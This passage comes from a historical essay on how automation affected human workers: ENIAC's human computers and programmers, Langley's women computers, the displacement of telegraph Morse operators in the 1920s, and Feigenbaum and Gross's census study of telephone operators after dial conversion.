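Reliable calculating machines did not sell widely until the 1870s. Daston finds that they did not get rid of human calculators and may have increased their number. Desk calculators and punched-card machines mechanised calculation but did not automate it. A desk calculator did one operation at a time, so a person still had to enter the figures, write down the answer and decide what came next. Punched-card machines could sort and add long runs of figures, but somebody had to wire their control boards and move the cards from one machine to another.

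Cheap labour could also keep machines out. The Mathematical Tables Project, a relief scheme whose computers often had only pencil and paper, existed partly to give people jobs, so it had little reason to save labour. The Army's wartime computers did save labour by looking up values in government-funded tables from the Depression years instead of calculating them again, according to *The Women of ENIAC*, a collection of first-hand accounts compiled by Fritz, a former ENIAC programmer.

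### From twenty hours to thirty seconds

The Army needed a separate firing table for every combination of gun and ammunition, according to the U.S. Army's *Electronic Computers Within the Ordnance Corps* (1961). Its Ballistic Research Laboratory in Aberdeen, Maryland, set up a second computing group at the University of Pennsylvania in 1942. *When Computers Were Women* (Light, 1999) includes a description of the work by Kathleen McNulty, one of the group's first recruits. She calculated a shell's path from the muzzle to the ground in steps of a tenth of a second, each of which took about fifteen multiplications and a square root.

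At that rate, a 60-second flight takes 600 steps and 9,000 multiplications. Weik (1961), in *The ENIAC Story*, puts such a trajectory at about 20 hours for a skilled person with a desk calculator, or two minutes a step. The differential analyser, a mechanical device that solved equations with rotating parts, took 15 minutes. ENIAC took 30 seconds, half the shell's flight time. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Need for Speed* gives only 12 hours for the desk calculator, perhaps for a shorter flight. The ENIAC figure is easier to check because the machine multiplied two ten-digit numbers in 2.6 milliseconds, so 9,000 multiplications would have taken about 23 seconds.

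The analyser was already 80 times as fast as a person, yet the Philadelphia group grew from about a dozen women and four men in the summer of 1942 to about 80 women and three men. The war kept adding to the work, and although the analyser produced trajectories, people with desk calculators still had to turn them into finished firing tables. The analyser also needed operators to set its starting conditions, guide its input curves by hand and replace its strings and bands. McNulty and her college friend Frances Bilas moved to operating the analyser within a few weeks of starting as computers.

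ENIAC cost the Army about $487,000. The American Physical Society's *December 1945* gives a human computer's pay as about $1,620 a year, so the same money would have paid one for about 300 years. Working 48 hours a week for 50 weeks a year, a person could have calculated about 36,000 trajectories by hand in that time, which ENIAC could have done in 300 hours.

That comparison leaves out repairs and set-up. Programming a new problem took weeks, because people had to set switches and plug in cables all over the machine. If six programmers spent three weeks on it, they used 864 hours, enough to calculate 43 trajectories by hand. ENIAC was well suited to long runs of similar trajectories, but a person with a desk calculator could still be the better choice for a dozen. Light points out that *The New York Times* left out the set-up when it reported in 1946 that ENIAC had solved in 15 seconds a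 problem that would take a trained man several weeks. Changes made in 1948 let the machine store its instructions, which saved much of the set-up time.

### Choosing the programmers

Herman Goldstine, the officer in charge at Philadelphia, recalled assigning six of the best computers to ENIAC. The women's accounts, in Fritz, make the choice sound more haphazard. Lila Todd, one of eight section supervisors, said that each supervisor had to name somebody she could spare. Supervisors could not be candidates, because the Army did not want to interrupt the regular work. Betty Jean Jennings, who had then been a computer for less than three months, remembered a meeting of about a dozen people, then an interview in which Goldstine asked whether she was afraid of electricity. She was the second reserve, and got in because one woman did not want to give up a nice apartment and the first reserve was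 on holiday.

The six had no manual, so they learned the machine from its diagrams and from the engineers. They broke the trajectory problem into steps ENIAC could follow, much as Prony's middle section had done with logarithms. They also set the switches, plugged in the cables and learned to trace faults to individual vacuum tubes. The night before the public demonstration in February 1946, their program calculated the trajectory correctly but kept calculating after the shell should have hit the ground. Betty Snyder worked out the cause overnight and fixed the error the next morning by flipping one switch.

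The job thus combined programming, operating and some maintenance, as the roles claim predicts. Their work as computers had also prepared the women for it better than adding columns of figures would have prepared Prony's hairdressers. Four of the six had degrees in mathematics, and all had calculated trajectories by hand or on the analyser. The Army nevertheless graded its computers as "subprofessional". Much of what the women knew was still useful at the machine, as it was for the compositors who moved to the Linotype. Marlyn Wescoff, however, had studied no mathematics at college and learned calculus in a course of about three months.

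### What happened to the others

Light counts nearly 200 women who worked as computers on the project. Fritz names at least nine wartime computers who programmed ENIAC, including the original six and three who joined after the war (Todd, Helen Greenman and Marie Bierstein). That is fewer than one in twenty, though he may not have traced them all.

Most of the rest did not lose their jobs directly to ENIAC. The Army moved the Philadelphia group back to Aberdeen in November 1945, when the machine was just starting its first problem, and Todd recalled being one of the few who chose to go. The laboratory was still hiring people to calculate by hand in July 1946, the month the Army accepted ENIAC. Two women who started that month, Homé McAllister and Winifred Smith, later became ENIAC programmers. The historian Paul Ceruzzi, in a message quoted by Edwards (2015), notes that Aberdeen used teams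 of human computers alongside ENIAC, punched-card machines and a computer built from telephone relays.

The end of the war probably did more than machines to push women out of computing. Most government research projects closed, and by 1946 the National Bureau of Standards had filled most vacancies on its computing staff with male veterans. The Department of Labor reported in 1948 that teaching and insurance were again among the main careers for women with mathematical training.

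The six did not stay at ENIAC for long either. Wescoff left in December 1946, shortly before she married, and Bilas left in 1948 to have a child. Ruth Lichterman stayed longest, until about two years after the machine moved to Aberdeen. Jennings and Snyder went to work for the company founded by ENIAC's designers, where Snyder wrote much of the software for UNIVAC, one of the first commercial computers. Jennings stopped work in 1951 and did not return full-time until 1967. Fritz credits only two of the women in his accounts, Snyder and Todd, with long careers in computing. ENIAC did create a new role, but most of the women who got it soon left for reasons that had little to do with the machine.

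By 1961 the Aberdeen Computing Laboratory's staff list no longer included human computers. Kempf's Army history lists 51 mathematicians, 15 electronics engineers, four punched-card equipment operators, 38 maintenance and support staff and 14 soldiers. These roles largely match the common summary. The list does not show how many of the mathematicians had once operated desk calculators for a living.

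### Langley's computers

The change took much longer at the Langley laboratory in Virginia, the main research centre of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which later became NASA. *When the Computer Wore a Skirt* (McLennan and Gainer, 2012) dates Langley's first pool of women computers, a group of five, to 1935. The women took over calculations that engineers had been doing. Langley employed 75 women computers in 1942 and had trained about 400 by 1946.

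According to a 1942 report, a human computer could do more in a morning than an engineer working alone could finish in a day. Calculation therefore moved from engineers to these lower-paid workers before it moved to machines. A junior computer started at $1,440 a year, while Langley often hired men with similar qualifications as junior engineers at $2,600.

The women read air pressures from photographs of wind-tunnel gauges, ran the calculations and plotted the results. In 1947 NACA acquired a computer from Bell, and a group of women led by Sara Bullock programmed it. Human computers still worked at Langley into the 1970s, or into the 1980s according to a separate NASA page. One likely reason is that electronic computers took over the calculations but could not read photographs. Specialised knowledge also mattered, as with Katherine Johnson, who joined in 1953 and calculated trajectories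 for the first American astronauts.

Some human computers learned to program on the job, but Christine Darden had already studied programming at college when Langley hired her as a computer in 1967. After five years without promotion, she moved into research on sonic booms and became an engineer.

Langley was unusual in letting women stay after they married and had children, and several stayed for decades. But it put Black women in a segregated section at first and kept them out of other professional jobs. One woman hired for the chemistry division ended up in the computing section because the chemistry division did not employ African Americans.

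McLennan and Gainer name many women who moved into programming, engineering or other work at Langley, but do not say what share of the 400 did so. Other NACA centres are even harder to assess. Gizmodo's *1940s Computer Power*, for example, uses archive photographs and captions to describe one group's long hours reading tiny images over a light table.

### How programming became men's work

Light argues that programming began as women's work because computing was already done by women. The ENIAC project treated building the machine as a job for men and programming it as a clerical job for women. An electronic computer project in Princeton also employed mostly women as programmers between 1946 and about 1951, but the Navy's Mark II computer had male operators.

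Goldstine told Light that hardware had seemed the important part at first, but programming became the bottleneck once engineers could build the machines. According to Light, by the time manufacturers had automated hardware production, programming had become a man's job with higher status than in the 1940s. She makes this point in a footnote, without dates or figures, so her article is better evidence for how programming began than for when men took it over.

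Employers' expectations about marriage and children probably contributed. Soon after the war, Jennings negotiated a contract to lead a new programming group at the University of Pennsylvania. The director of research hesitated, and she realised he was afraid she would become pregnant and leave. He signed once she assured him that she planned to work for several years. She built the group from recent graduates, both men and women, and trained them herself. Those whose later lives she knew about had outstanding careers in computing, but they were new to the field. Most of the wartime computers had already left.

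### Missing names

The women's employers left few records that could show how many moved on. Most of NACA's women computers got no credit on reports, though McLennan and Gainer found several who had co-written reports with engineers. Smithsonian Magazine's *Hidden Figures and Human Computers* (2018) therefore overstates the case when it says that the computers' names never appeared on reports. The War Department's press releases about ENIAC left out its programmers, and an Army recruitment advertisement used a photograph with them cropped out. American University's *In Their Footsteps* describes how the researcher Kleiman identified two of the programmers in another picture by reading about the project and interviewing people who had worked on it.

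Oral histories record details that staff lists omit, such as how people learned to use a machine that had no manual. They are less reliable for showing what usually happened. Fritz collected his accounts around 1995, fifty years after the events, and resolved the more serious inconsistencies himself. Nearly all of the ten women who contributed had programmed ENIAC. One exception was Ruth Rauschenberger, who worked on bombing tables until 1950 and left to raise a family. Fritz thought she was typical of the many human computers who never became programmers, but historians looking for pioneers have less reason to search for these women.

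Two other groups barely appear in the records. About sixty members of the Women's Army Corps took the first military course in ballistics calculation at the University of Pennsylvania in 1943. None became an ENIAC programmer, probably because the Army was about to discharge them. The civilian computers mostly did not know they were there. Other women helped to build ENIAC itself, some of them after working on production lines in the vacuum-tube industry, but Fritz could not find out their names.

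## Government surveys: telegraph operators, 1915 to 1931

The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its surveys of telegraph work between March and July 1932. They cover large parts of the trade, and some report how many Morse operators an employer kept, but unlike the accounts of ENIAC's programmers, they don't name individual workers. The surveys were part of a larger programme that, according to the Department of Labor's *Twentieth Annual Report of the Secretary of Labor* (1932), also included studies of displacement in industries including cigars, car tyres and cargo handling.

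### From Morse to typing

A news agency sent its stories over a main telegraph circuit, with a branch, called a drop circuit, to each newspaper. A Morse sender could go no faster than the slowest receiving operator, and the Bureau put the usual speed at about 35 words a minute.

Most printer telegraphs ran at 60 words a minute. The operator typed either straight onto the line or onto a punched tape, which kept feeding the line at a steady speed even if the operator paused. At the newspaper, the only work left was for an office boy to tear off the sheet now and then.

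Stockbrokers had used automatic receivers for much longer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1932) traces the idea to 1866 in its June study of tickers, the machines that print market prices on a paper ribbon. Prices suited a machine better than news did, because every subscriber wanted the same letters and figures. News agencies edited many of their stories for different regions and types of newspaper, and somebody had to send each version separately.

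The Bureau's counts for the main news agencies show how the change went.

| Year | Morse drop circuits | Printer drop circuits | Morse operators | Printer operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1915 | 854 | 79 | 1,114 | 11 |
| 1922 | 1,181 | 416 | 1,549 | 67 |
| 1929 | 408 | 2,037 | 625 | 229 |
| 1931 | 398 | 2,317 | 586 | 335 |

From 1915 to 1922 the news agencies added Morse operators as well as printers, because the news business was growing. After 1922 the printers improved, and by 1929 the agencies had cut 924 Morse jobs, or 60% of the total. They cut only 39 more in the next two years, so the Depression can explain very little of the loss.

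### Fifteen operators' work

The Bureau then worked out how many Morse operators could have done the printers' work in 1931. Counting part-time posts as fractions of full-time ones, the agencies had 243 sending posts and 1,937 receiving posts on their printer circuits. Morse would have needed a person at each of them:

243 + 1,937 = 2,180.

Morse was also slower, so the same number of words would have needed more circuits and more people:

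2,180 × 60/35 ≈ 3,737.

That is about fifteen times 243. Most of the gain came from automatic receiving, which multiplied each operator's output by 2,180/243, or about nine. The higher speed multiplied it by a further 60/35, or about 1.7. The Bureau considered 60/35 a cautious ratio, and the British telegraph service seems to have gained more. It had given up Morse by September 1934. That month, the Otago Daily Times' *The Morse Code* (1934) reported that a teleprinter operator could send 100 messages an hour, against an average of 36 by Morse.

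The fifteenfold figure counts only operators, and including other employees can make a large difference. In the ticker study, output per operator in the New York Stock Exchange's local ticker service rose seventeenfold between 1890 and 1930, but output per employee rose only 4.6 times. The number of operators grew from 8 to 17, while the number of other employees grew from 12 to 140. The Bureau did not say what the other employees did, so it is unclear how many of them maintained the machines. At one of the large news agencies, total employment was about the same in 1931 as in 1922, partly because the agency had hired more reporters and editors.

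The agencies would not have employed 3,737 Morse operators even if nobody had invented the printer. The Bureau warned that some of the news would not have gone out at all, and some small newspapers could not have afforded a Morse circuit. On the state circuits, which made up nearly half of the total, papers received about twice as many words as they had by Morse, for about the same money. Still, the Bureau thought most of the growth in news had other causes, including the First World War, national sports and national advertising.

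A lower estimate starts from the number of Morse circuits. The Bureau calculated that the agencies would have had 1,601 circuits by 1931 if the number had kept rising by the same amount each year after 1922 as before. At the 1922 ratio of operators to circuits, they would have needed about 2,100 operators. They actually employed 921 operators of both kinds, so on this basis the printer reduced employment by about 1,200 jobs, a third of the 3,494 in the Bureau's main calculation. The true figure is probably higher, because printers were already taking some of the growth before 1922.

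### Where the Morse operators went

The news agencies had about 960 fewer Morse jobs in 1931 than in 1922, and they kept fewer than 40 Morse operators on as printer operators. They filled vacancies temporarily during the changeover and let go the operators with the least seniority. One agency paid for operators to move to other cities where it had posts.

Other employers did little better. The railway study in the May 1932 issue of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Monthly Labor Review* cites an early survey by the railways' telegraph superintendents, and the July issue gives figures for six prominent stockbroking firms.

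| Employer | Printer operators | Kept or transferred from Morse |
|---|---|---|
| Railways, 1916 | 34 | 10 |
| News agencies, 1931 | 335 | Fewer than 40 |
| Six stockbrokers, 1931 | 174 | 19 |

The figures for the agencies and brokers leave out any Morse operator who lost a job at one firm and found printer work at another. Even so, Morse operators got a much smaller share of the new keyboard jobs than compositors had of the Linotype jobs, most likely because the printer telegraph needed little of the old skill. An ordinary typist could run one after a few days' practice, and knowing Morse didn't help, because the machine did the coding.

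Printer operators also earned less than Morse operators. The gap was wider in commercial telegraph offices, which handled the public's telegrams, than at the news agencies. Women took many of the new jobs in the commercial offices. By 1931 printers carried nearly 90% of one large company's telegrams, and men made up only about 40% of operators. The Bureau estimated that about half of the Morse operators in the principal offices were displaced. Employers' preference for women cannot fully explain why so few Morse operators moved to the printer, because the news agencies hired hardly any women and still kept very few of their Morse operators.

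For several years, many of the displaced operators could still find Morse work with stockbrokers. Stockbroking was booming, and brokers needed skilled operators to send orders to the exchanges and report back. The Bureau called their demand for Morse operators up to 1929 unprecedented, though it did not count how many of the operators came from the news agencies. In the same years, tickers were taking over the brokers' other telegraph work, which was sending prices to branch offices. Brokers began to use printers for orders too in 1927. By 1931 the six firms employed 159 Morse operators and 174 printer operators, and two of the firms had found other work for 17 displaced Morse operators.

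Sometimes the new machine needed no dedicated operator. A car manufacturer had linked four plants by Morse, with a sender and a receiver at each. When it installed printers, ordinary typists handled the messages. All eight Morse operators lost their posts, and the company hired no one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics pointed out that somebody in an office usually had to type a message anyway, and the printer sent it as it was typed. People still operated the machine, as the roles claim predicts, but only as a small part of a clerk's day. In 1931 the telephone and telegraph companies began connecting customers' printers directly to each other, which moved still more of the sending out of telegraph offices.

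### Jobs that lasted a few years

Partial mechanization could create work for Morse operators before further mechanization eliminated their jobs. One exchange in the ticker study began extending its service to other cities in 1923. A Morse operator sent the prices to each city, where a ticker operator put them on the local circuits. As the service grew, the number of operators rose from 12 in 1924 to 27 in 1929, about half of them using Morse. The exchange then connected all its tickers directly to one sending station, and in 1930 it had only four operators, although it had more tickers than ever.

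The fastest tickers also changed how people divided the work. The New York Stock Exchange's new machine of 1930 printed 500 characters a minute, faster than one person could prepare the prices, so several typists punched separate tapes, which a machine combined into one. Work with the faster machine also included inspection, with "comparers" checking each tape against the reports from the trading floor. On one day in September 1930, 17 operators supplied prices to 8,623 stock tickers in the United States and Canada.

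### Railways: the skill first, then the job

Railways used the telegraph mainly to control trains. An operator at each signal station held up the next train until the station ahead reported that the line was clear. From 1907 the telephone began to replace the telegraph for this work and for sending orders to trains. With the telephone, operators no longer needed to know Morse, but each station still needed an operator. The number of telegraphers and dispatchers on the larger railways rose from 39,744 in 1908 to 43,061 in 1913.

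Automatic signals also removed the need for someone at the station to set them, because a train set the signals behind it as it ran over an electrical circuit in the rails. From 1927 a dispatcher could also use a keyboard to work signals and switches many miles away, following the trains as moving lights on a model of the track. On one 30-mile stretch, this released seven telegraphers, because the dispatcher now did work that had needed a telegrapher at each point along the line.

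The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that the number of railway telegraphers, telephone operators and signal-tower staff fell by a third between 1921 and the end of 1931. Total railway employment also fell by a third, but the timing was different, so the Depression may not explain the loss of these jobs.

| Group | Change, 1923 to 1929 | Change, 1929 to the end of 1931 |
|---|---|---|
| Telegraphers, telephone operators and signal-tower staff | −16% | −22% |
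| All railway employees | −4% | −33% |

Before the Depression, jobs in this group disappeared four times as fast as railway jobs in general. The Bureau concluded that technology was the main cause, because a small station needed about the same number of operators whether traffic was heavy or light. This reasoning is convincing for the 1920s. But more than half of the jobs the group lost after 1923 disappeared after 1929, when railways were also cutting staff of every kind, which makes the effect of technology much harder to separate from the general cuts in those years.

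### Relay offices

A telegram often had to change circuits at a relay office. One operator took it down, a route clerk read the address and passed it to the right desk, and another operator sent it on. The printer telegraph made sending faster, but somebody still had to type the message again.

By the early 1930s the news agencies had found a way to avoid this for stories that went to every region unchanged. When New York sent such a story to Chicago, a machine called a reperforator punched it onto a new tape, which went straight into the transmitters for other circuits. Ordinary telegrams were harder to relay this way because each had its own destination. In the 1940s Western Union, the largest American telegraph company, brought reperforators into its relay offices. A clerk read the destination on the incoming tape and pressed a button for the right outgoing circuit, and the machine sent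 the message on.

In this case the machine took over the slower task. At 60 words a minute, retyping a 30-word telegram takes half a minute, while reading the address takes a few seconds. But no machine of the time could easily read addresses, so the order in which the tasks were mechanized does not show whether the time they took or the difficulty of mechanizing them mattered more.

### Jobs lost and opportunities lost

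The Bureau often wrote of "employment opportunities lost" rather than jobs that people had held and lost. By this it meant jobs that would have existed if employers had met the same demand without the machine, so the number lost depends on an imagined alternative.

The number of job opportunities lost can be much larger than the actual fall in employment. In another study from 1932, the Bureau looked at the watchmen and gatemen who guarded railway crossings. Their number fell by 3,172 between 1924 and 1930, but the Bureau put the opportunities lost by the end of 1930 at 44,343. That was the number of extra people needed to work all the crossings' existing protection by hand. Railways would never have hired so many, because a flagman on duty round the clock cost $3,170 a year, against $250 for an automatic signal and bell, and some crossings with a signal would otherwise have had only a fixed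 sign.

The result also depends on the starting date. The New York ticker service had 17 operators in 1930. It would have needed 53 at the productivity of 1920, a loss of 36 job opportunities, and 288 at the productivity of 1890, a loss of 271. Receiving by Morse instead of by ticker would have taken more than 10,000 people, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics thought such estimates too hypothetical to have much practical significance. It still considered the displacement of Morse operators by tickers very large, though impossible to measure.

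The two counts are useful for different questions. Jobs lost is the better measure for operators already employed, while lost opportunities are an attempt to count the new operators a growing trade would have hired. Morse jobs at the news agencies fell by 963 after 1922, but the loss to new operators is uncertain and could be anything from several hundred to a few thousand.

The Depression makes both harder to interpret. The number of market tickers in use fell from 13,736 in 1929 to 11,178 in 1931, so brokers would have needed fewer operators even without new machines. Any estimate of lost opportunities for those years also depends on how much telegraph service customers would have bought at Morse prices during a slump. For the operators, when they lost their jobs probably mattered more than which machine replaced them. A Morse operator let go by a news agency in 1925 had a good chance of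 finding work with a broker, but by 1931 brokers were replacing their own Morse operators.

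## Company archives and linked censuses: telephone operators

The telegraph surveys of 1932 counted jobs but did not follow the operators who lost them. Feigenbaum and Gross have now studied both the machines and the people for telephone operators. They searched AT&T's archives for the company's reasons for replacing its operators and for taking so long to do it. In their 2024 study, they used census returns to trace thousands of individual operators and compared the operators' fortunes with those of younger women who started work after the machines arrived.

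### Why large exchanges were expensive

In a large city, a local call usually needed two operators. An "A" operator saw a lamp light up, asked the caller for the number and passed the call to a "B" operator, who rang the other telephone and completed the connection. The A operator also timed the call and wrote the ticket for the bill. At busy times an A operator handled 200 to 300 calls an hour and a B operator 800 to 1,000. In a small town one woman could do both jobs.

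Possible connections grow much faster than subscribers do, so Feigenbaum and Gross treat the cost of manual switching as growing with roughly the square of the number of subscribers, *Q*:

cost = *c* × *Q*²/2,

where *c* is the cost of serving each possible pair. If a machine lowers *c* by a given amount, it saves 100 times as much in a city with 10,000 subscribers as in a town with 1,000.

The formula probably exaggerates. Between 1902 and 1917 the number of telephones in the United States rose about fivefold and operators still connected nearly all calls, yet the industry's employees per million calls fell from 15.5 to 12.0. These national figures include linemen and clerks, and they average thousands of small exchanges with a few enormous ones, so conditions in the big cities could have worsened without the figures showing it. From 1917 to 1922 the number of women employed per million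 calls did rise, from 7.8 to 8.4.

AT&T also worried about running out of operators. In a 1930 memo, it warned that at the current rate of growth it would soon need most of the country's eligible young women. The company was partly responsible for the shortage because it had strict hiring criteria and hired no Black operators until after 1940.

### A machine in search of a use

Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invented automatic switching in 1889. He supposedly wanted to get rid of the local operator, a competitor's wife, because she was diverting his calls. In the system that developed from his invention, each turn of a dial sent electrical pulses that moved selectors at the exchange until they completed the circuit.

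Companies independent of AT&T bought the machines first, often for small rural exchanges that could not easily provide an operator around the clock. These exchanges had too few calls to keep operators busy, while large cities had the opposite problem.

AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found no material savings. In 1904 it studied the machines that independent telephone companies were using in Chicago, Dayton and other cities, and from 1907 it ran almost continuous trials. It opened its first dial exchange in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. By 1930, 32% of its telephones had dial service, and by 1940, 60% did. The last conversion took place at midnight on 4 June 1978 on Santa Catalina Island, off California, which had about 2,000 residents.

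### One task tied to all the others

Feigenbaum and Gross give two reasons for the delay. The first is that AT&T had built its whole business around operators. Callers asked for an exchange by name and then gave a four-digit number. A dial could send only digits, so AT&T printed letters beside the numbers to let callers dial the start of the exchange's name. It also had to replace telephones and directories, find new ways to monitor calls, and sometimes construct new buildings. State regulators had to approve new charges. Customers had to learn to dial, partly from films shown in cinemas, and some resented doing the operator's work themselves.

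To show why such links matter, Feigenbaum and Gross model a firm with several activities, such as billing and directories. Each activity has a task of its own and also relies on one shared task, which they call an integral task. Here that task is switching. In simplified form, the cost of each activity is

*g* = 1 − (α/2) × (number of its two tasks automated) − β × (1 if both tasks use the same method, 0 if not).

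The firm saves α/2 for each task it automates, and a further β if the two tasks fit together. Suppose α is 0.20 and β is 0.15. Each activity then costs 0.85 if everything is done by hand and 0.65 if everything is automated. If the firm automates only switching, the cost rises to 0.90, even though the machine is cheaper than the operators, because switching no longer fits the other tasks. Automating switching alone raises costs whenever β is greater than α/2.

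Changing everything takes more money at the start. A firm with ten activities must invest $10,000 in each one and another $10,000 in switching, for a total of $110,000. If costs are in dollars, it saves 20 cents on each activity, or $2 per unit of output, so it must sell 55,000 units to recover the investment. This example leaves out the full model's assumption that costs also rise with the number of activities. As in Gans and Goldfarb's example of linked tasks, the firm may do best to change many tasks together or none.

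Nobody can measure β from the archives, though the long list of adjustments suggests it was large. The independents' earlier start is consistent with a large β, since a company building a new exchange had fewer existing arrangements to change. But the fit did not have to be perfect, as AT&T ran manual and dial exchanges side by side for nearly sixty years, with special switchboards to link them.

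The second reason for the delay is that the machines were profitable only in large markets until they improved or the markets grew. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities had at least some dial service, against 79% of the next 50, 31% of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7% of the rest. The share of young women in work, a rough measure of how hard it was to find operators, did not predict which cities converted. According to the 2024 study, cities where operators had formed a union by 1920 were about nine percentage points more likely to convert by 1940, but population was a much stronger predictor.

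AT&T's position as a regulated monopoly may also have affected the pace of automation. Regulation probably encouraged the company to automate, because it could use the investment to justify higher charges. Britain automated its exchanges between 1912 and 1976 and Australia between 1912 and 1991, both under a state postal service. So the long delay was not unique to AT&T, but none of the three cases can show whether competition would have shortened it.

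### Who worked for the telephone company afterwards

Feigenbaum and Gross studied how the conversion to dial service changed the workforce by comparing telephone employment in smaller cities before and after the switch. The table converts their main estimates from logarithms into percentages. These are approximate, particularly for the rarer occupations, because many towns had no workers in those occupations.

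| Group | Change after conversion |
|---|---|
| Women operators aged 16–25 | −41% |
| Women operators aged 26 and over | −28% |
| Women clerks | +11% |
| Male electricians | −10% |
| Male electrical engineers | +14% |
| Male mechanics | +7% |
| Managers | +9% |
| Inspectors | +5% |
| All telephone workers | −23% |

The roles claim has some support here, since mechanics, engineers and inspectors all became more common, but there were very few of them to begin with. In the 2022 version of their census study, Feigenbaum and Gross call the growth in engineers and clerks "minuscule compared to the decline in operators". Some of the growth in engineers may also have been a change of title, since electricians and electrical engineers together fell from 3.8% of workers across the whole industry in 1920 to 3.2% in 1940. Feigenbaum and Gross interpret the shift from electricians to engineers as demand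 for people who could install new systems as well as service old ones. The figures cover local telephone companies, so they mostly leave out the people who designed and built the switches at AT&T's manufacturing company, Western Electric.

Much of the operators' work went to neither a machine nor a new employee, because callers now dialled for themselves.

Telephone companies had more operators after two decades of conversions to dial than before, with about 135,000 in 1920, 182,000 in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940. The network had grown, and operators still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and the exchanges without dials. Another 41,000 operators worked private switchboards in hotels, hospitals and large firms in 1940, up from 6,000 in 1920.

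The makeup of the operator workforce changed more than its size. Telephone companies employed about 92,000 young, white, American-born women as operators in 1920 but only 42,000 in 1940, while the number of other operators rose from 42,000 to 110,000. The share who were married rose from 12% to 40%. The calls that still needed an operator were harder to handle and required experience, so a common first job became one held mainly by older women.

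### Comparing cities before and after the dial

No list of AT&T's conversions to dial exists, so Feigenbaum, Gross and their assistants read more than 26,000 newspaper pages to date them. They focused on 2,846 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, where the company usually switched everyone to dial at once. Of these cities, 261 converted before the 1940 census.

The dates often differed for reasons that had little to do with local jobs. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got the dial in December 1924. Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, waited until March 1939. This makes it possible to use one city as a guide to what would have happened in the other. In outline, the equation is

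outcome = city effect + year effect + β × (1 if the city has converted, 0 if not).

Suppose that operators make up 4% of young working women in two towns, and only one town then converts to dial. Ten years later the share is 2% in that town and 4.5% in the other. The estimated effect is −2.5 percentage points, not −2, because without the dial the first town's share would presumably also have risen to 4.5%. The method fails if the shares were already changing differently in the two towns. Larger cities converted earlier, so Feigenbaum and Gross allowed cities of different sizes to follow different trends. They found that before conversion, young women's employment had been changing in much the same way in converting cities as in others.

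The number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80% as soon as a city converted, and did not recover. This eliminated close to 2% of the jobs held by young white American-born women in the city. Many more than 2% of young women lost a chance at the job, because turnover was up to 40% a year, according to AT&T's memos. At that rate, an exchange with 100 operators would hire 400 new ones in ten years. About 14% of white American-born women born around 1900 probably worked as operators at some point.

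### Young women entering work

Employment among young women did not visibly fall as the number of telephone operators declined. Among white American-born women aged 16 to 25, the share working as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, while the share working in any job rose by 0.03 percentage points. They were also no more likely to be married or in school.

The employment figure is uncertain. Its standard error is 0.43, so it is only 1.6 standard errors from a fall of 0.66 points, which would mean that nothing replaced the lost jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross acknowledge that they can rule out such a fall only at slightly above the 10% level. The evidence that particular jobs grew is better. The table shows percentage-point changes in the share of working women in each occupation.

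| Occupation | Aged 16–20 | Aged 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operator | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Typist, stenographer or secretary | +0.49 | +0.55 |
| Restaurant worker | +1.20 | +0.44 |
| Beauty parlour worker | +0.12 | +0.11 |
| Sales clerk | +0.18 | −0.02 |
| Other office clerk | −0.21 | −0.31 |

Apart from the fall in operators, only the restaurant figures and the 21–25 figure for typists and secretaries are clearly different from zero. If the women who would have been operators had spread across other jobs in proportion to the size of each job, the restaurant share for the two age groups together would have risen by about 0.06 points, but it rose by 0.81.

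Secretarial work paid about as well as operating a switchboard, but restaurant work paid less. Feigenbaum and Gross estimated the loss by scoring each occupation on what women in it typically earned in 1940. The average score fell by 1.9% among working women aged 16 to 20 and hardly changed among those aged 21 to 25. The fall for the younger group seems too large, because only 1.9% of them had lost operator jobs, and their replacement jobs would have had to pay almost nothing to lower the average that much. A fall of about 0.7%, the bottom of the margin of error, is easier to believe. So entrants as a group probably kept their chances of employment, but some of the youngest ended up in worse jobs.

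### Finding the same women ten years later

Incumbents are harder to study than entrants because most women changed their surname when they married, which makes them difficult to follow from one census to the next. Feigenbaum and Gross therefore used FamilySearch, a public website where people build family trees and attach old records to them. If somebody had attached both the 1920 and the 1930 census to a woman's page, they could link the two records even if her surname had changed.

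They started with about 157,000 operators from the 1920 and 1930 censuses and linked 27,473 of them (about 17%) to the next census. For most of these operators, they also found working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhood and traced these women the same way.

People usually build family trees for their own ancestors, so women who never had children may be missing more often. Feigenbaum and Gross used details from the first census to give more weight to the kinds of women the website tended to miss, but they could not tell from that census who would have children later. They found that operators in converting cities were as likely to be linked as operators elsewhere, so the missing women are less likely to distort the comparison.

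The next table shows the effect of conversion on operators' situation ten years later, in percentage points, by age at the first census. The estimates come from the strictest comparison, between each operator and her own matched neighbours.

| Ten years later | All | 16–20 | 21–25 | 26 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator in the telephone industry | −8.1 | −5.0 | −8.3 | −12.0 |
| Other job in the telephone industry | +1.0 | +1.4 | +0.4 | +2.3 |
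| Operator in another industry | +0.3 | +0.5 | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| Working at all | −3.6 | −2.8 | −3.2 | −7.5 |

In cities without the dial, about 24 of every 100 operators were still operators ten years later. Conversion to dial reduced that number by about eight. Roughly one of those eight had another job in the telephone industry, between three and four were not working, and by subtraction about three were in other lines of work. Among women over 25, most of the loss came from women who were no longer working. For the two younger groups, the estimated effects on employment are too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

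The claim that displaced workers themselves moved into jobs with the new machines therefore mostly fails for operators. Only about an eighth of the displaced women moved to another job in the telephone industry. The census categories do not show how many of those jobs involved the new machines, but almost none of the technicians were women.

Those who found other work tended to be in lower-paid occupations. Among women still working after ten years, operators from unconverted cities were in occupations that paid about 8% more than their neighbours' occupations. For operators from converted cities, the advantage was only about 2%. Feigenbaum and Gross describe this as a 5% fall in one group and an 8% rise in the other. But they compare operators with their neighbours at a single date, so the result seems better described as the loss of most of an advantage. Conversion also made operators about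 ten percentage points more likely to be in a lower-paid occupation than the one they started in. These figures are based on typical pay for each occupation, so they cannot show whether a woman's own wage fell.

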